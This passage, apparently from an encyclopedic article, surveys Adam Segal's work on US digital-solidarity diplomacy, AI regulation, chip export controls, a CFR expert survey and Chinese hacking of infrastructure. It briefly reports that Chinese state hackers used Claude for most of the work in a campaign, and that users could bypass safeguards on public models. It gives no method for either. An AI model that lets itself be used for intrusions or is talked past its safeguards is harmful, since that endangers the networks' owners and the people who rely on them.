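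One investment program is an example of how the infrastructure effort was supposed to work. The State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) contributed $8.45 million, which their partners used to raise more than $300 million for internet and digital finance companies in emerging markets. The companies had to use secure network equipment.

The department was more hopeful about state conduct than Segal's panel had been. It noted with approval that 39 states had been willing to hold others publicly accountable by July 2021, compared with 27 that had pledged in 2019 to cooperate in doing so. The panel had found public blame largely ineffective against hackers. Both views can be right if public blame mainly reassures the victim and keeps the coalition together. The panel saw a similar use for norms.

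The department thought AI might change the world faster than the internet had, and that governments needed to avoid the slow bargaining that had delayed common rules for other digital technologies. It saw uses for AI in farming, health and disaster preparation, and dangers including disinformation, surveillance and cyberattacks. It relied mostly on voluntary measures, including safety commitments from fifteen companies, a G7 code of conduct and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries called for transparency from developers of frontier AI. It also wanted to help poorer countries use AI, and noted that the energy demands of chips and data centres could keep them from developing their own.

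In GovCIO Media & Research's *State Cyber Plan for Digital Solidarity Tackles Tech Diplomacy*, Segal called digital solidarity a "counter position" to digital sovereignty, an idea he said many authoritarian states were promoting. The State Department argued that countries become more secure, and even more "self-determining", by working together.

The department criticised close allies as well as authoritarian states. It complained that allies had taken up digital sovereignty, and promised to argue against data localisation, network usage fees and digital services taxes. A European government could find solidarity on these terms very similar to American trade policy.

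In a Federal News Network interview, Tom Temin asked Segal whether the United States already had solidarity with the countries likely to join. Segal answered that even close allies disagreed about privacy and access to data, but that the more important audience was countries "on the fence", such as Brazil, India and Indonesia. He said Washington could work on trusted technology with governments that were "backsliding" politically, and he did not think of digital solidarity as an alliance or as democracies against authoritarian states.

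This answers Pielemeier and Riley better than anything in the 2022 report, but it has a drawback. *A New Future for Digital Solidarity*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, described the aim as collaboration among governments that prioritise technologies that respect rights. A government that is becoming less democratic may want American cables and cloud services without changing how it treats journalists. Segal said that rights were central to the strategy, but did not explain how Washington would choose between protecting rights and working with such a government.

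### Help for Costa Rica

US aid to Costa Rica was an example of digital solidarity in practice. In 2022 ransomware attacks on government networks disrupted health care, tax collection and customs, and President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency. After a year of repeated attacks, the United States announced $25 million in aid, which paid for hardware, software, licences and technical staff who worked inside the Costa Rican government. American officials then helped the country's technology ministry set up a central security operations centre to monitor government networks and investigate and respond to intrusions. Longer projects train Costa Ricans to do this work themselves.

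The aid package came late, a weakness the department knew about. Albania got help sooner. Its prime minister asked for support in July 2022, after an attack that Washington attributed to Iran, and American technical teams deployed quickly. Sanctions on Iran followed, and more than $50 million to strengthen Albanian networks came later.

Temin suggested that this work sounded like a job for USAID. Segal agreed that the agency had a role, but said the department had learned from Albania, Ukraine and Costa Rica that after an attack, a country needs people who can expel the intruder as well as rebuild the network. That also takes the FBI and the military's Cyber Command. Congress created a dedicated fund so that the State Department could send such help faster. The department also planned to have an officer trained in cyber and digital policy at every embassy, though Segal conceded that these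 would be existing diplomats with extra training, not new posts.

### Objections and the change of administration

Other objections concerned American policy outside the strategy. CyberScoop's *State Department wants 'digital solidarity' at center of tech diplomacy* pointed out that the United States was recommitting to an open internet just after passing a law to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok. *Digital Solidarity in U.S. Foreign Policy* (2024) placed the strategy alongside the Biden administration's export controls and investment restrictions on China. The strategy mentions export controls only as a tool against spyware. An undecided country could reasonably ask whether the United States might one day restrict its access to chips too.

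Technology companies were concerned instead about the US Trade Representative's decision in October 2023 to withdraw American support for proposed world trade rules on the free flow of data. The industry association CCIA read the State Department's language on market access and data flows as a "pivot", but the strategy contains nothing as concrete as the digital trade agreement at the top of the 2022 panel's recommendations.

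In February 2025 Segal received the International Policy Impact Award for his influence on the strategy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Announcing the Winners of the Second Annual Cyber Policy Awards* (2025). By then Donald Trump was president again. The institute reports that Segal said the 2024 document's effect might be somewhat limited because the law required the new administration to write its own strategy. He still expected many of the document's ideas to guide the administration because they served American interests.

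The department meant its plan to cover three to five years, but much of what the plan relied on was gone sooner. On the day he took office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, one of the strategy's stated foundations. USAID, a partner in many of the aid programs, closed that July. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's reorganisation of the department placed the cyber bureau under its senior economic official and moved much of the security work to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, separating subjects that the strategy was meant to combine. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations. They included the Freedom Online Coalition, which the United States had chaired in 2023, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which it had helped found to match countries with cyber aid.

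Segal's prediction was partly right. In July 2025 the United States joined other UN members in agreeing on a permanent forum for talks on cybersecurity, much as the strategy had proposed. That month Trump also ordered a program to export complete American AI systems, from chips to applications. The new administration still wanted other countries to build on American technology, but it was much less interested in the aid and shared institutions meant to earn their trust. Governments deciding between solidarity and sovereignty now had to consider that American help might end after an election.

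## Current work on artificial intelligence and Chinese hacking

Since leaving the State Department, Segal has written mainly about AI and about Chinese hacking of American infrastructure. He co-wrote a proposal for an AI regulator, a survey on AI and world politics, and a long report on Chinese hacking, and nothing on record shows who contributed which idea. His own opinions are easier to identify in a February 2025 interview, a 2026 essay and a September 2026 article introducing the hacking report.

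### Regulating AI companies

Three weeks after the 2024 presidential election, Segal and Sebastian Elbaum, then CFR's technologist-in-residence, published *Artificial Intelligence Priorities for the Next Administration*. They urged the incoming Trump administration to create an AI Commission, arguing that the market often rewards companies for releasing a product before they can be sure it is safe, and that no existing agency had the expertise, resources and authority to check.

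Elbaum and Segal modelled the commission on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which oversees vehicle safety. The commission would write federal AI rules, inspect systems, check that they were good enough for their intended uses and penalise companies for failures. It would also investigate incidents and could recall a system. They expected these powers to make companies improve their quality control.

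The comparison with cars leaves some gaps. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the road safety agency mostly steps in after something goes wrong. Elbaum and Segal did not say whether an AI company would need approval before a release. AI models would also be harder to recall than cars. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't retrieve one that people have downloaded. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful downloadable model two months later.

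Elbaum and Segal also wanted more public money for AI research in universities. The National Science Foundation spent over $800 million on such research in 2023, while OpenAI's costs for training and running models could reach $7 billion in 2024. Elbaum and Segal feared that universities would lose the ability to judge AI systems independently, which would presumably be a problem for a commission too.

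In the 2025 interview, Segal added that some regulation could help innovation by giving companies stability, since a single federal law would spare them fifty different state laws. He also favoured national standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

A year or so later, Segal asked in *The AI Balance of Power* whether companies or the state should govern AI, and left the question open. American companies invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefence AI research in fiscal year 2025. Companies also understand their models better than regulators do. Segal thought companies might set safety standards that limit what governments can do later, or cut a weaker country off from AI during a dispute over taxes.

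Segal criticised the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The two had fallen out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk even though American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal thought this looked like an attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other companies. He advised Washington to build strong relations with AI companies and keep a regulatory environment that supports innovation. He warned that "overstepping or politicizing the relationship" could slow innovation and make other countries distrust American technology.

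The proposal and the essay are compatible if overstepping means punishing a company for political reasons. Segal wanted a predictable balance between companies and the state, and a commission that investigates incidents under known rules would be more predictable than the Pentagon was. But the essay doesn't mention a commission, inspections or recalls. Segal may have lost interest in the idea, or it may have been mainly Elbaum's. The power to recall AI models also looks more dangerous if the government behaves as Segal described.

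In June 2026, the administration showed how a recall might work without a commission when it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's most advanced models, which returned on July 1. CFR's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* attributed the restrictions to reports that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models and that users could sometimes bypass the safeguards on public ones. A commission would investigate incidents like these. But the restrictions also caused uncertainty among companies using the models to repair software, and a commission's recall could easily have done the same.

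Segal wrote that if scaling laws continue to hold, superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every field, could arrive in three to five years and would transform geopolitics. Many leaders of AI companies believe in these laws, under which models improve at predictable rates as developers make them larger and add data and computing power. Segal added that superintelligence "is not a given" and that progress might require new breakthroughs. He was more dismissive in a 2025 remark that AI's boosters had spent a decade promising human-level systems within two to five years.

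The condition is probably too simple. Scaling laws describe how AI improves with more computing power, but they don't guarantee that anyone can keep supplying the money and electricity, or that the improvements will lead to superintelligence. Segal's policy advice also fits one side of the condition much better than the other. He thought companies with superintelligence could use cyberattacks or exotic new weapons to seize power. If that is a serious possibility, good relations and supportive regulation are a rather weak response.

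### DeepSeek, chip controls and the American lead

DeepSeek's chatbot caused alarm in January 2025 because it rivalled the best American systems and seemed to have cost very little to build. Nvidia, the American company that designs most advanced AI chips, briefly lost about $600 billion in market value. In his Council on Foreign Relations interview the next month, Segal called the comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, a bit of an exaggeration. The widely quoted cost of $6 million covered only the last stage of training. Some analysts put DeepSeek's total investment at about $1.3 billion and its stock of Nvidia chips at 50,000. Segal accepted that the company had made an important advance in model design, which reduced the number of chips it needed.

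He also disliked the word "race". The space race had an end point, which was reaching the moon first. Nobody knows where AI will end up, and it might turn out to be a fairly narrow tool. Segal also doubted that whoever came first could keep the lead, since DeepSeek had shown how fast rivals could catch up. This argument is weaker if AI systems start to improve themselves. Segal's 2026 essay allows for that possibility, and says the countries behind might then never catch up.

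Segal thought American export controls on chips were having an effect but that it was too early to judge them fully. The Biden administration introduced them in October 2022, revised them a year later, and tried in its last weeks to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power through the cloud. DeepSeek's chief executive had called chips the company's biggest constraint.

Segal's main argument for the controls concerned diffusion, the spread of AI into wide use across an economy. He took the idea from Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who thinks Washington pays too much attention to breakthroughs and too little to adoption. Electricity, for example, changed war through its many ordinary uses rather than through electric weapons. A company may be able to train one excellent model with a limited supply of chips, but serving millions of users every day takes many more, so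 DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that the controls failed.

Segal argued that controls would not stop China from innovating and that the United States also had to invest in its own capacity. The controls had even pushed Chinese universities and companies to work together more closely. In *DeepSeek*, where Froman (2025) collected the views of CFR's fellows, Elbaum similarly thought the shortage of Nvidia's best hardware had probably driven some of DeepSeek's clever optimisations.

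Supporters of strict controls answer that China would pursue self-sufficiency anyway. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes Beijing as hedging by subsidising Chinese chipmakers while Chinese companies keep buying foreign technology where they can. On this view, selling those companies more chips makes hedging easier, while refusing slows their AI and adds little to Beijing's motivation. The argument is plausible for subsidies, which Beijing would pay in any case, but it fits less well with the change Segal saw in Chinese universities.

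In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* gave a qualified defence of the decision. Export controls can damage other American interests, including the global market position of American companies, so Washington has to weigh that damage against the advantage it wants to protect. Even a short delay for China might be worth a great deal if superintelligence is close, but the lost sales matter more if it is not.

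Segal's case for controls doesn't depend on superintelligence, because the supply of chips also limits how widely China can use ordinary AI. He is closer to the supporters of controls on that point, but he shares Brookings' concern about whether other countries will adopt American technology, and he hasn't explained how much market share he would give up to slow China down. In January 2026 the administration eased controls by starting to license some advanced chips case by case, according to CEPA's *US Chips and China*. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* noted that controls now also cover remote cloud computing, the loophole Segal had mentioned.

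In the 2025 interview, Segal predicted that the United States would stay at the cutting edge of AI for "five to ten years". Figures in his later essay partly support this. In May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in GPU clusters, the linked chips that train and run AI models, while China had 15 percent. In 2024, the United States produced forty notable models and China produced fifteen. But China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, and the American lead depends partly on attracting them. Segal thought immigration restrictions and flat funding for basic research put that lead at risk, much as he had in *Advantage*.

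### A survey of foreign policy experts

On July 30, 2026, CFR published *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by CFR senior fellow Jessica Brandt, Segal and two research associates. It reports what survey respondents, rather than Segal himself, expected by 2035 from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time.

CFR emailed its individual and corporate members and a network of foreign policy institutes, and received 362 responses between April 30 and June 16. Only 237 people answered every section. Respondents used one slider to indicate how many actors would be able to build frontier AI, from two or three to dozens, and another to indicate whether major countries would follow common, enforceable rules or each run a competing system.

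Respondents to CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order* gave governance a mean score of 32 on a scale where 100 means fully coherent, and more than 80 percent scored it below 50. The questionnaire itself used the reverse scale, so the raw average was presumably about 68.

The surveyed experts disagreed about who would build AI. About 46 percent expected it to stay concentrated and 54 percent expected it to spread to many producers, and only a tenth chose a score between 40 and 60. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* suggests that the split arises because people who trust scaling laws expect frontier AI to remain too expensive for most countries and companies, while others expect a breakthrough to make it cheap. Segal's essay leaves the same question open.

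The small majority for diffusion depends heavily on who answered. Of the respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected concentration, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 and older, who made up 41 percent of everyone who gave an age. Among respondents aged 35 to 64, about 57 percent expected concentration, so a younger sample would probably have reversed the result. Seventy-three percent of respondents rated their knowledge of international relations at four or five out of five, but only 39 percent rated their knowledge of AI that highly. Of those who gave a location, 84 percent were in North America, a serious limitation for a survey about global order.

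In their takeaways, Brandt and Segal wrote that more than 70 percent of respondents considered a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. But respondents had actually answered a question about how much an accident would shift their forecasts if it happened within three years. They thought an accident would make governance more coherent, but they did not rank it as the most likely trigger for change.

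In a survey of CFR members, three quarters of respondents expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over states, and nearly 70 percent thought the leading AI companies would gain the most. Only 5 percent expected courts, regulators and other domestic institutions to keep pace with AI. Segal shares these worries, but because he is a CFR scholar, the survey is not very independent support for his views.

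### The Cyber Gap

In the September 2026 report *The Cyber Gap*, Matthew Ferren and colleagues argued that Chinese hackers had moved beyond espionage to pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to an adversary's critical systems in peacetime so as to disrupt them in a conflict. Ferren had helped write the Biden administration's cybersecurity strategy, and his co-author Rush Doshi directs CFR's China Strategy Initiative. The report identified water, energy, telecommunications and transport networks as targets. Hidden access to a water utility is hard to explain as ordinary spying, because a utility holds few secrets worth stealing. Such access would be useful to China if an American president had to decide whether to defend Taiwan, because China could interrupt services in the United States.

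CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* describes two Chinese campaigns that show the difference. Salt Typhoon penetrated American telecommunications networks to collect intelligence. Volt Typhoon, which CSIS attributes to military hackers, entered American military installations overseas and showed it could sabotage them. A month after *The Cyber Gap* came out, Kapko (2026) reported in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that Volt Typhoon had infiltrated hundreds of critical infrastructure networks through a rapidly changing series of hijacked devices.

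This is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show how much damage China could do or when it would try. Iranian operations give some indication of the damage. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Segal and Ferren, 2026) describes attacks in July on water utilities in at least twelve states. Some of the utilities reportedly lost control of their equipment and then water pressure. If Iran's hackers can do that, China's probably can too. Segal said in 2013 that the few states capable of a disabling strike would hold back unless a military crisis had already begun, which is the situation pre-positioning prepares for.

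Attackers can use AI to find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can patch them, but defenders can also use it to find and fix the same flaws. CFR's *Scaling Intelligence* gives an example of each. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a campaign against about thirty targets. In 2026, Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to check its Firefox browser and found 271 vulnerabilities in a single evaluation.

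Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* argues that defenders are now limited by the work of confirming flaws, writing patches and installing them, rather than by finding flaws. In his December 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, Segal said that companies and agencies were rushing to patch newly discovered flaws, and that the patches seemed to be causing many of the recent outages, including Microsoft's. A small water utility may have nobody who can install a patch safely, so attackers could benefit from AI there long before defenders do.

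This is why the report's warning that the United States leads China in AI "only by months" matters. The lead is roughly the time American defenders have to repair their software before Chinese hackers get similar tools. The warning need not contradict Segal's 2025 forecast, which was about how long the United States would stay ahead, not how far. The United States could lead for ten years without ever being more than six months ahead. A narrow lead is easier to lose, though. In his CFR article on the report, *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*, Segal writes that China is developing models that "will match" the top American ones and that the gap is narrowing. If he meant that China will match the best American models of the time, and not just today's, his 2025 forecast looks too optimistic.

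The report's strategy has four parts. Washington would first get a clearer view of Chinese campaigns by requiring large technology providers to share information and by placing sensors on the systems that run physical infrastructure. It would punish China through offensive cyber operations, court-approved seizures of hackers' networks and economic penalties. Security rules, AI tools and legal liability for vendors would make American networks more resilient. The government would also rebuild its cyber workforce and agencies, because the authors think the other measures can't succeed otherwise. Compulsory information sharing is a considerable change from the voluntary sharing Segal described in *The Hacked World Order*.

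Under vendor liability, a software company could have to pay for shipping an insecure product. The argument for it resembles the one for the AI Commission. Customers bear most of the losses from bad security, so companies have little reason to delay a release. But it is hard to decide what counts as insecure. If a mature browser contains 271 flaws that an AI can find in one evaluation, almost every large program is defective in some sense. Liability for every flaw would punish careful companies along with careless ones, and it could discourage volunteers from maintaining widely used free software. A more workable law would hold vendors liable only if they had failed to take reasonable precautions, which now probably include checking the code with AI. Segal acknowledged that some of the report's eighteen recommendations would require costly investments by industry.

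The proposal for more offensive operations is harder to defend, partly because Segal and Ferren concede that past American operations disrupted individual campaigns without meaningfully reducing China's capacity. Ferren had argued in CFR's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* that such operations could not substantially diminish Beijing's campaigns, and that putting offence before defence was a dangerous mistake. Segal explains that offence would allow time for the slower repairs. That is consistent, but it only makes sense if the repairs happen, and disrupting a network like Volt Typhoon's may not provide much time because its devices are quickly replaced.

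*Not Out of Control* (Herpig, 2026) partly supports the idea of imposing heavier consequences on Beijing. Herpig argues that Beijing tolerates reckless behaviour by its hackers because this lets it run many campaigns at once, and that it will probably stop only when the consequences become too severe. But China's leaders presumably value hidden access to American power and water systems much more than they value sloppy contractors, so the consequences would have to be more severe to make them give up that access. Segal admits that some of the measures carry a real risk of retaliation.

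Export controls are one of the penalties the report suggests, but they create a conflict between Segal's two subjects. The United States already restricts chip sales to slow Chinese AI. If those restrictions stay in place whatever China's hackers do, they give Beijing no reason to stop the hacking. Washington could offer to lift them in return for restraint, but that would give up part of the AI lead that its cyber defenders need.
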